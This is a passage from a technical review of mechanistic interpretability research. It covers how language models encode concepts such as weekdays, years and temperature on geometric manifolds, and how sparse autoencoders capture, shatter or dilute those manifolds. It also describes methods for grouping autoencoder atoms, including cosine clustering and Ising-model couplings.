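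Anything correlated with z stays in the average. In the Haiku data, for instance, a count of 140 can occur only in texts wrapped at 140 characters or more, so the averages for high counts could include information about line width. The risk is probably small there, because the model represents the width at the line-break tokens and not throughout the line. The risk is greater when one variable determines another.

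Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the addition and multiplication of two-digit numbers in three open models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. If a researcher groups the activations by the last digit of the answer and finds a shape, that shape may belong to the product of the two last digits instead. To check for this, the team listed the related concepts in advance, projected them out of the activations and fitted the shape again. They counted the shape as owned by the concept being tested if its advantage over a smooth baseline curve grew, and as inherited otherwise.

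Of the 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing they tested this way, 81% had inherited shapes. Only 46 passed all four tests, which required that the shape be owned rather than inherited, that the concept be decodable, that a named shape clearly beat the baseline, and that the output depend on the shape. The ownership test is strict because it counts a shape as inherited even if removing the related concepts leaves it unchanged, or if the representation is simply the sum of the related concepts' representations. Owned and inherited shapes also affected the output about equally often. Still, a shape found with labels may belong to a variable other than the labeled one.

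### Testing a list of candidate shapes

A researcher who has the mean vectors still has to decide what shape they form, and often does so by looking at a plot. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replaced this judgement with a score. Their method starts from labels and a candidate shape, which a researcher specifies as a formula for the distance between any two labels. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and let δ = |y_i − y_j|. If the dates form a line, the ideal distance is δ. If they form a circle of radius 1, it is the length of the chord between them:

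d(y_i, y_j) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The two candidates differ most at the new year, because the first and last days of the year are as far apart as possible on the line but in the same place on the circle.

The method then looks for a linear projection W, from activation space to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It does this by minimising

Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)²

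over all pairs of examples. The fit is scored by its stress, calculated on examples that played no part in the fitting:

S = Σ (‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

A stress of 0 means that the distances between projected activations exactly match the ideal distances, and a projection that sent every activation to the same point would score 1.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidate shapes: a line, a semicircle, a logarithmic version of each, a continuous circle, a discrete circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. They used short prompts about three people, each with a date or other expression of time. When the question was who did something first, a circle fitted the dates best. When the question was who was born in spring, clusters fitted best at the end of the prompt. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but the durations in the prompts were logarithmically spaced, so that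 shape may come from the data. Randomly reassigning the labels gave a much worse fit (higher stress), which shows that the method doesn't find its candidate shapes in arbitrary data.

Choosing between the candidates is less reliable. Their scores were often close, and the researchers resampled the data 500 times to pick a winner for each task. With enough resampling, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant, so the winning shape may fit only slightly better than the runner-up. The researchers suggest that a model may use several equally valid shapes.

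Once the labels and formulas are in place, the fitting, the scoring and the search across layers and shapes are automatic. Tiblias and colleagues recovered more than 60,000 manifolds this way. People still have to write and label the prompts, choose which tokens to examine and supply the list of shapes. The researchers acknowledge that the method tests hypotheses and does not discover entirely new ones. Given a curve like the six-dimensional twist in Haiku, it would still rank the seven candidates, and only a poor score for the top one would suggest that none of them fit.

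The Manifold Probe, the method that Modell introduced, also needs labels but does away with the list of shapes. It learns a smooth function f of the concept together with the weighted sum of the activation that best predicts it, by minimising

Σ (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for a wiggly f. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out the useless solution where f is constant. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These functions serve as the coordinates of the curve, and a further regression finds the direction in activation space that goes with each.

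Modell fitted the probe to half of a set of 29,503 songs, films and books, labelled with their release dates. Researchers using this probe no longer have to guess the curve's shape, but they still have to guess the variable. Adding points from the fitted curve to Llama 2 7B's activations moved its answers towards a chosen year, with some success. For the largest models, the probe might need tens of thousands of labelled examples.

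### The five things a target supplies

A hand-built target supplies the following, and an unsupervised method needs a substitute for each.

1. The variable. A researcher decides to look for the character count and to keep it apart from the line width. An unsupervised method would have to propose its own candidates, by finding parts of the activation that belong together, and a person or another model would then have to work out what each one represents.

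2. The inputs. A researcher can write text that covers the whole range of the variable and breaks its links with other variables, as the 28 line widths did for the count and the characters remaining. An unsupervised method would need a large and varied body of ordinary text, and a way of picking out the tokens where the unknown concept is present. If some values are rare in that text, a continuous curve may look like a few separate clusters.

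3. The values that order the points. With labels, everyone knows that 41 comes between 40 and 42. Without them, the order has to come from the activations, for example from which points are nearest neighbours. This is harder when a rippled curve bends back close to itself. Even a perfectly recovered curve would come without units or a known direction, so someone would still need a few labelled examples to read it.

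4. The averaging that removes other concepts. Without labels, there are no groups of activations to average. An unsupervised method has to separate the concepts within each activation, and for that it needs an assumption about how they combine. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few of their atoms are needed at a time.

5. The criterion of success. A researcher can compare a probe's predictions with the true counts, and can say in advance what should happen when one count replaces another. An unsupervised method needs some other measure of whether it has found a whole manifold. Reconstruction error is not enough, because a method can rebuild activations accurately while splitting a curve into many pieces. Other possible checks are whether the same shape reappears when the method is run again, and whether moving along it changes the output in an orderly way, but there are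 theoretical limits to what any method can recover without supervision.

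## How sparse autoencoders split a manifold

Sparse autoencoders are obvious candidates to replace a hand-built target because they need no labels and researchers have already trained large ones on many models. But an autoencoder needs several atoms to represent a curve, and it can combine them in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish capture, where a few atoms together represent the whole manifold, from tiling, where many atoms each cover a part of it.

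### Capture, shattering and dilution

Take a manifold with embedding dimension k, and let z_i(x) be the coefficient of atom D_i at the point x, measured from the manifold's centre. The autoencoder captures the manifold at precision ε if one fixed group S of k atoms is enough for every point:

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} z_i(x) D_i‖ ≤ ε

The atoms in S act as coordinate axes. The same atoms are available everywhere on the manifold, and the sizes of their coefficients give the position. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) calls this "compact capture".

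In tiling, the set of active atoms encodes position on the manifold. The extreme form is shattering, where different regions use almost disjoint sets of atoms, so moving along the manifold switches from one atom to the next. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. The number of atoms then depends on the size of the manifold, not on k, because a longer curve needs more tiles.

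In dilution, several atoms are active in each region and neighbouring regions share many of them, but no group as small as k covers the whole manifold. The total number of atoms is often about ten times k, because they partly duplicate each other. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the worst case for interpretation, because diluted atoms fire together only some of the time, whereas shattered atoms exclude one another, which is a recognisable pattern.

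### When low error guarantees capture

Under some conditions, an autoencoder that reconstructs a manifold well must also capture it. Let the coherence μ of a dictionary be the largest absolute inner product between any two of its atoms, all of length 1. A coherence of 0 means that all atoms are perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues' subspace-recovery theorem has three conditions:

- The sparsity matches the manifold's dimension: the manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and some group of k atoms spans exactly that subspace.
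- The coherence is low: μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error is at most λ at every point on the manifold.

The autoencoder then captures the manifold with an error of at most λ times a constant that depends on μ and k.

The proof compares two sets of coefficients for the same point. The set c represents the point exactly using only the k spanning atoms, while the autoencoder produces the set z. Both give nearly the same vector, so D(z − c) has a length of at most λ. Because the atoms are nearly perpendicular, large coefficients can't cancel each other out. The coefficients in z outside the group of k must therefore have a sum of order λ, so dropping them barely changes the reconstruction.

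The theorem assumes an idealised way of computing coefficients from activations, called orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure repeatedly picks the atom that best matches what remains of the activation, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, and subtracts their combined contribution. A real autoencoder uses a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, so it may pick different atoms. The theorem also assumes that training has produced k atoms that span the right subspace, but whether training does this is a large part of what we want to find out.

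Another gap is that the exact coefficients c may be negative, but those of a standard autoencoder may not. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) notes that this restricts a group of atoms to a cone. With non-negative coefficients, two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. A third atom in the same plane would raise the coherence to at least 0.5, because three lines through a point in a plane can't all be more than 60 degrees apart. The theorem's limit for k = 2 is 0.33, so a standard autoencoder that reconstructs the whole circle can't meet its conditions. For the six-dimensional curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the limit would be 0.09.

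### A circle worked by hand

A circle of radius 1 shows how an autoencoder can have a low error without capturing anything. Place N atoms evenly around it, like the hours on a clock face, and allow only one to be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best approximation is cos φ times that atom, which leaves an error of sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, where φ = π/N, so

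worst error = sin(π/N)

This is 0.38 for 8 atoms and 0.10 for 32. Averaged over the circle, 8 atoms recover 95% of the variance and 32 recover 99.7%. Those would be excellent scores for a real autoencoder, but the 8 atoms reconstruct the circle as eight dashes with wide gaps between them. Each dash is 0.08 long and points towards the centre.

Now allow two neighbouring atoms, D₁ and D₂, to be active together. If the angle between them is θ = 2π/N, a point at an angle φ past D₁ is

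x = [sin(θ − φ) / sin θ] D₁ + [sin φ / sin θ] D₂

For any N of 3 or more, both coefficients are non-negative and the reconstruction is exact. It stays exact if all the atoms rotate by the same angle, so we can't tell from the reconstruction error how many atoms share the circle or where they point. A person who looked at one atom wouldn't see a circle. With N = 8, for example, each atom is active on a quarter of the circle, where its coefficient rises to a peak and falls again.

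Keeping a few atoms and setting the rest to zero exposes the fragmentation. With N = 8, all the atoms together recover 100% of the variance, but no two recover more than 32%. Two perpendicular atoms would recover all of it if their coefficients could be negative.

The circle also shows why training may favour more atoms than necessary. The standard objective penalises the sum of the coefficients, and for two active neighbours the average of this sum over the circle is

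tan(π/N) / (π/N)

The sparsity penalty is 1.27 with 4 atoms, 1.05 with 8 and 1.003 with 32. Reconstruction is perfect in each case, so adding atoms lowers the objective.

### More tiles or more features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this happen when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The atoms spread out around the circle, and each covered a smaller arc as the number of atoms rose from 4 to 8 to 24. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. They worried that in a model with many features, an autoencoder could use so many of its limited atoms to cover common manifolds more finely that it would have fewer left for rare features.

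They treat training as a problem of dividing N atoms among the features. Let p_i be the fraction of activations in which feature i is present, and L_i(n_i) the loss on that feature when it has n_i atoms. Training then minimises

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

If each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one atom is enough to represent it, and a second doesn't help. The best dictionary of N atoms then gives one atom to each of the N most frequent features, and a larger dictionary represents more features.

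For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as n^(−β) and that the frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), where i is the feature's rank. In the best solution, an extra atom is worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

n_i ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

When α < β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β < α, the loss on common manifolds falls so slowly that there is always something to gain from another tile. The commonest manifolds then keep a fixed share of the atoms however large the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as

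N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold with β far below α, and all the others were on-off directions. An autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

The model assumes that each atom serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues say that neither assumption holds in practice, but they make both for convenience. Whether real autoencoders are in the bad regime depends on α and β, and they could not determine either value.

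To estimate α, they looked at Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the atoms by how often each one fires, and the frequencies fell off with a slope between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate is doubtful even if each atom stands for one feature, because the slope in their own formula is −(1 + α). That would make α negative and put the autoencoders in the good regime. Another indirect estimate, based on the exponents of scaling laws for language models, would put α between 0.07 and 0.34.

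The value of β depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This may be because the encoder applies a fixed threshold to a weighted sum, which picks out the same arc only if all the points are equally far from the centre. Concepts in real models also vary in strength, as in the cone-shaped calendar groups in GPT-2. Michaud and colleagues regard this variation as the best argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

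They also looked for direct signs of dense tiling. If thousands of atoms shared one low-dimensional manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Few did in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and even one such pair breaks the coherence condition in the theorem. But in the one autoencoder they examined, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. Near-duplicates were more common in an autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image model, but they may be copies rather than tiles.

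### Tests on synthetic manifolds and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their account on synthetic data, where they knew every manifold. They used eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments) with six variants of each, and placed each of the 48 manifolds in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size so that larger ones would not dominate the autoencoder's training. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained top-k autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million of these sums, and varied the number of active atoms from 3 to 25.

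Capture was measured by picking, one at a time, the atoms whose directions explained most of a manifold's variance, and setting all other coefficients to zero. R² then measured how much of the manifold's true contribution the chosen atoms reconstructed. An R² near 1 with only k atoms means the manifold was captured.

The autoencoders captured manifolds best when the number of active atoms was close to the true sparsity of the data. The manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so four at once need about ten coordinates. The autoencoders shattered the manifolds with far fewer active atoms and diluted them with far more. The right number is hard to choose for real models, because their true sparsity is unknown and a single setting has to suit every concept. Fel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, ran a similar synthetic test in which a top-k autoencoder reached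 an R² of 0.53 for individual manifolds, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for methods that learn directions in blocks.

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five designs: the standard design, with a penalty on the coefficients; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom; top-k; BatchTopK, which applies the top-k limit across a whole batch of activations; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. The main analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, which left 16 of the 25 listed for these designs.

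The manifolds came from labelled prompts, such as "They are {age} years old", and included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays, years and political bias. A few principal components described each manifold well, but the autoencoders needed many more atoms. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the variance explained kept rising as the researchers added atoms, and levelled off well beyond the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. This test used the same procedure as the synthetic one but is less exact, because the true contribution of each manifold in a real model is unknown.

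The years are an example of dilution. Llama's activations for a series of dates lie on a helix. When the researchers plotted the ten strongest atoms of each autoencoder against the year, most atoms had smooth, overlapping peaks. In most of the autoencoders, some atoms followed the last digit and fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 would therefore activate one atom for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither indicates that the years lie on a single curve.

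An autoencoder's design affects where the boundaries between atoms fall. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and coloured each by its most active atom. Different atoms were most active for different days, but the top-k autoencoders divided the space by angle, while the standard ones used flat boundaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that every design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the autoencoder can detect.

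Llama's autoencoders use more atoms than a manifold needs, but neither study measured how many rare features they miss as a result. These results therefore don't show that the autoencoders have the problem Michaud and colleagues described.

### What dilution might explain

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several familiar complaints about sparse autoencoders: two training runs give different dictionaries, steering with a single atom is brittle, and automatic labels mislead. The evidence is strongest for the first complaint.

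On the circle, a rotated set of atoms works just as well as the original, so two runs need not learn the same atoms, though their atoms should still span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues tested something similar by comparing autoencoders of different designs. The atoms' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly, but their activity on points from a particular manifold matched well. Because the designs differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the random starting point.

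In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of initialisation by training 96 top-k autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, with only the initialisation changed. They counted an atom as recurring in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of atoms recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable atoms were not random, since together they occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the subspace from one run was a good approximation to the subspace from another.

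They also built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 independent directions and 20 directions that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 independent directions almost perfectly in every run. They recovered the plane too, but an atom within it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, which is the same ambiguity as on the circle.

It is less clear that manifolds such as the years or the weekdays cause the unstable atoms in GPT-2. The unstable subspace had an effective dimension about 60% of that of the activations. This is far larger than that of any single manifold discussed so far, although the subspace could contain many. The unstable atoms also had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and mostly responded to spelling fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results demonstrate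 one possible mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable atom.

Dictionaries can also differ simply because they were trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of atoms closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference's. More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

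Steering by increasing the coefficient of a "Tuesday" atom pushes a Tuesday activation outwards, away from the circle, rather than around it towards Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B support the general idea. When they steered in a straight line, the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention by a total that was on average 2.8 times as large as when they followed the manifold. But their straight lines ran between the average activations for two values and did not use single atoms, so the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

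Other results on steering with atoms are mixed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering works better when several similar atoms are combined, as expected if the atoms tile the same manifold. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three nearly perpendicular atoms that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. Neither result involves a known manifold. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering with single atoms can outperform simple baselines, so it isn't always brittle.

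The automatic labels of individual atoms can hide the manifold they tile. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows two atoms on the temperature manifold in Llama, automatically labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is right about its own end of the scale, but someone who read them separately would take them for two topics and would not learn that the model represents temperature as a scale. Nobody has measured how often this happens, or whether labels are worse for atoms that tile a manifold than for other atoms.

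Labels can also mislead when no manifold is involved. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied atoms whose strongest examples were statements such as a chatbot's disclaimer that it is an AI. Steering with these atoms made Qwen3-1.7B switch to a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B write as "we". Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, and the automatic labels could still score well. Few of the atoms reappeared from one run to the next, so in this case the instability revealed a failure that was not visible from the labels. For a real manifold, the group of atoms may recur even if the individual atoms do not, which is why Bhalla and colleagues went on to look for groups by analysing which atoms fire together.

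## Grouping features after training

The atoms that tile a manifold are all in the autoencoder's dictionary, but nothing marks them as belonging together. Several research groups have therefore trained or downloaded an ordinary sparse autoencoder, then tried to work out which of its atoms cover the same manifold.

It makes more sense to group atoms than activations, because an atom ideally belongs to only one manifold. Older methods such as subspace clustering group the data points themselves, on the assumption that each lies on a single shape. But an activation usually combines several manifolds, so it would belong to several groups at once.

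### Clustering by direction

Engels and colleagues found their weekday circles by clustering atoms that point in similar directions. They reasoned that training tends to spread many atoms over the plane of a circle, so neighbouring atoms will have a high cosine similarity.

They first tried this on synthetic points in ten dimensions, each lying on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an autoencoder with 64 atoms and asked for two clusters, which matched the two circles exactly. The test was easy because no point combined both circles and the researchers supplied the number of clusters.

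On language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between atoms and cluster them.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activations from that cluster's atoms alone, skipping any activation on which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and look for a shape, either by eye or with the irreducibility scores.

The second step takes the place of averaging in a labelled study, since it removes most of what other concepts contribute to the activation.

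For GPT-2, they used a public layer 7 autoencoder with about 25,000 atoms. They split the atoms into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots for roughly 500 of them. The most interesting clusters represented the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

Their autoencoder for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each atom to its two most similar atoms, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 atoms. They inspected roughly 2,000 of them and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and irreducible.

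The Mistral plots contained some points that a labelled search might have missed. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues later searched ordinary web text for other concepts that might fill the gaps between weekdays. They took short excerpts ending in a weekday and projected the final activation onto the plane of the ring. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. But some of that spread could come from the preceding text shifting all seven days equally. To remove these shifts, they put each of the other six days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions. They concluded that natural text does not systematically occupy the gaps.

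Engels and colleagues also tried to rank the GPT-2 clusters automatically. They projected each cluster's reconstructions onto the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, calculated the separability and mixture indices in each plane, and averaged them. They then sorted the clusters by

separability × (1 − mixture index)

The weekday cluster ranked 9th of 1,000, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th, so someone who looked at only the top 30 would have seen all three. But the ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. Ranking the clusters on each index separately, then scoring each cluster by the minimum of its two positions, moved the month cluster down to 105th.

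They could not explain why they found so few shapes. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may not be many multidimensional features to find.

### Why similar directions are not enough

Bhalla and colleagues argue that atoms can represent the same manifold without pointing in similar directions. When a few atoms together capture a manifold, they may be nearly perpendicular, and atoms that tile different regions of a manifold can point in very different directions.

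Clustering can still recover a tiled circle, because each atom resembles its neighbours and the links form a chain. With N atoms evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/N), which is 0.71 for eight atoms, 0.50 for six and 0.31 for five. At the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral, a ring of six atoms would just hold together, while a ring of five would split into single atoms. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because when Engels and colleagues lowered it too far, all the atoms merged into one cluster. When they raised it too far, every atom ended up alone.

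The calendar may have been an easy case. Its points in GPT-2 roughly form a cone, so the atoms probably share a component along the cone's axis, which makes them all more similar to each other. On a cone whose sides are at 45 degrees to its axis, even a ring of four atoms would have neighbours with a similarity of 0.5. The method would be more likely to miss a manifold whose atoms lack this shared component.

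Clustering atoms by direction also misses other relationships between them. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each atom of a GPT-2 autoencoder as a graph of the tokens that often appear near its strong activations, with links between tokens that occur close together. Clustering these graphs produced families of atoms that clustering by direction did not recover. The families cover punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code templates. They are not manifolds, though, and clustering the graphs complements clustering by direction.

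Engels and colleagues suggested combining cosine similarity with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both atoms are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This would link atoms that are active together, whatever their directions. But it would not help with shattered manifolds, whose atoms are rarely active on the same token, because their Jaccard similarity would be close to zero, as it is for unrelated atoms.

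### Fitting an Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues look at when atoms are active and ignore their directions. Simply counting how often atoms are active together would be misleading, because an atom that is almost always active overlaps with every other atom, and two atoms may be active together only because each tends to occur with a third. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the researchers use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists have used to study groups of neurons.

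They first reduce each atom's coefficient to an on/off value: s_i = +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. They then model the probability of a whole pattern of on/off values as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The field h_i accounts for how often atom i is active in general, so an atom that is nearly always on gets a large field and weak couplings. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between atoms i and j. It is zero exactly when the two are independent once the state of every other atom is known.

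Fitting this formula directly would require a sum over every possible pattern, and a dictionary of c atoms has 2^c of them. The researchers instead fit the probability of each atom's state given all the others:

P(s_i = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2h_i − 2Σ J_ij s_j))

This amounts to a logistic regression for each atom, with the constraint that J_ij equals J_ji. The fit also uses regularisation to discourage large couplings that the data do not support. The calculation is still large, because a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs.

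A positive coupling means two atoms tend to be active together, as they would if they jointly covered the same part of a manifold. A negative coupling means one tends to be inactive when the other is active, as with atoms for separate regions. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings within a group. An average near +1 in a small group indicates capture, an average near −1 in a large group indicates shattering, and an average near 0 in a large group indicates dilution.

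To find the groups, they take the absolute value of every coupling and run the Louvain algorithm, which searches for communities with stronger internal links than expected by chance. Taking absolute values matters because atoms that exclude each other may cover the same manifold. They then apply PCA to each community's coefficients and check for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional shape.

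### An indirect correlation that disappears

A made-up example with three atoms shows what the couplings add. Atom A is active on temperatures, atom C on wind directions, and atom B throughout weather reports. Here are their states on 1,000 tokens:

| | A and C on | Only A on | Only C on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| B off | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All tokens | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

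A and C are in the same state on 820 of the 1,000 tokens, which gives a correlation of 0.64, so a method based on correlation would probably group them. But when B is on, C is on 90% of the time whether A is on (405 of 450) or off (45 of 50). When B is off, C is on 10% of the time, again regardless of A. So A provides no information about C beyond what B provides.

With three atoms, the coupling between two of them is a quarter of the logarithm of their odds ratio, with the third atom's state held fixed. For A and C, with B on, this is

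J_AC = ¼ ln[(405 × 5) / (45 × 45)] = ¼ ln 1 = 0

With B off the result is the same. For A and B, with C on, it is

J_AB = ¼ ln[(405 × 45) / (5 × 45)] = ¼ ln 81 ≈ 1.10

By symmetry, J_BC is also 1.10. A and C are no longer directly linked, but B still connects them. In a full dictionary, A would ideally have stronger links to other temperature atoms, and C to other wind atoms. The community search could then separate the two groups.

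This works only if the dictionary has an atom for weather reports. Without B, the model would have only the bottom row of the table, and the coupling between A and C would be ¼ ln[(410 × 410) / (90 × 90)], or about 0.76. The method also can't remove a link between two concepts that depend on each other directly, so it may merge their manifolds.

Real atoms are much less active than these three. In the dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues used for their search in Llama, about 64 of the 32,768 atoms are active on each token, so an average atom is active once in 512 tokens. Two unrelated atoms with this frequency would be active together about once in 262,000 tokens. It would therefore take millions of tokens to tell whether two atoms exclude each other or are just rare, which makes shattered manifolds hard to detect.

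The rule that a zero coupling means independence assumes that every on/off pattern is possible. A top-k autoencoder breaks this assumption because it limits the number of active atoms, so one active atom can keep an unrelated one off. The Llama search used BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so this effect is probably weaker there.

### Comparing five measures of similarity

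Bhalla and colleagues tested the couplings on the synthetic data with 48 known manifolds. When the autoencoder had about 8 to 16 active atoms, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds. The blocks were weak with fewer active atoms and fragmented with more. The fragmentation matters because Llama's autoencoders appear to dilute manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that dilution, unlike capture and shattering, does not produce well-defined communities, which is why they need the PCA check.

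They then compared five measures on atoms from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of the atoms | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | Sizes of the coefficients | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not among the best |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one atom is active when the other is | Among the best |
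| Ising coupling | Direct link, given all other atoms | Among the best |

The ground truth for this comparison covered only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The researchers used labels to choose the top three atoms for each, which gave nine atoms and 36 pairs, of which nine pairs belong together. A measure succeeded if a plot of its values showed three clear blocks, and they report no numerical score.

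The comparison gives little reason to prefer Ising couplings to conditional co-activation, which takes far less computation. Conditional co-activation can produce clear blocks only if atoms on the same manifold often fire together, so these nine pairs did not test mutual exclusion, where the Ising model should have an advantage. The test also did not include pairs of concepts chosen for their strong indirect correlation, like the temperatures and wind directions above.

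Cosine similarity failed on a set that included the days of the week, even though Engels and colleagues had used it to find them. The two results are compatible because they come from different models and autoencoders. Clustering can also connect two dissimilar atoms through others that lie between them, and with only three atoms per manifold, those intermediate atoms may be missing.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared three ways of drawing the shape that a group of atoms covers. They used the atoms' coefficients as coordinates, rebuilt the activations from the group alone (as Engels and colleagues did), and projected the original activations onto the subspace that the atoms span. For days and colours, projection came closest to the shape in the original activations. This is plausible, because a reconstruction has kinks and gaps where atoms switch on and off, while a projection does not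 depend on the coefficients. But a projection also includes anything that other concepts contribute in the same subspace. That would be a bigger problem in ordinary text than in these prompts, which varied little apart from the concept being tested.

### What the search found in Llama

For the full search, Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK autoencoder at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The atoms for temperature, colours and political bias formed distinct communities with coherent shapes. The researchers had assembled labelled data for nine manifolds in this layer, but they do not report whether the other six, including weekdays and years, also appeared as communities.

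The search also found a manifold that the researchers had not looked for. It represents uncertainty in scientific text, and position on it encodes the degree of measurement error or imprecision. Unsupervised search is useful here because few researchers would have thought to build a dataset for this concept. But the evidence for this manifold is much weaker than for the weekday circle. The paper shows a plot of it but reports no steering experiment, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it. The paper presents it as a demonstration that the method can generate hypotheses. A researcher could test this one by writing sentences that describe different amounts of measurement error and following the usual procedure for a labelled study.

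Neither the main text nor the appendices report how many communities were found, how many were coherent, or who judged them. Goodfire has published further examples from the same pipeline, which it describes as surprisingly rich and specific, but it gives no totals there either, so the success rate can't be calculated. Four good communities out of ten would be impressive, but four out of several thousand would be about as low a yield as Engels and colleagues had with Mistral.

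### The case for a workaround

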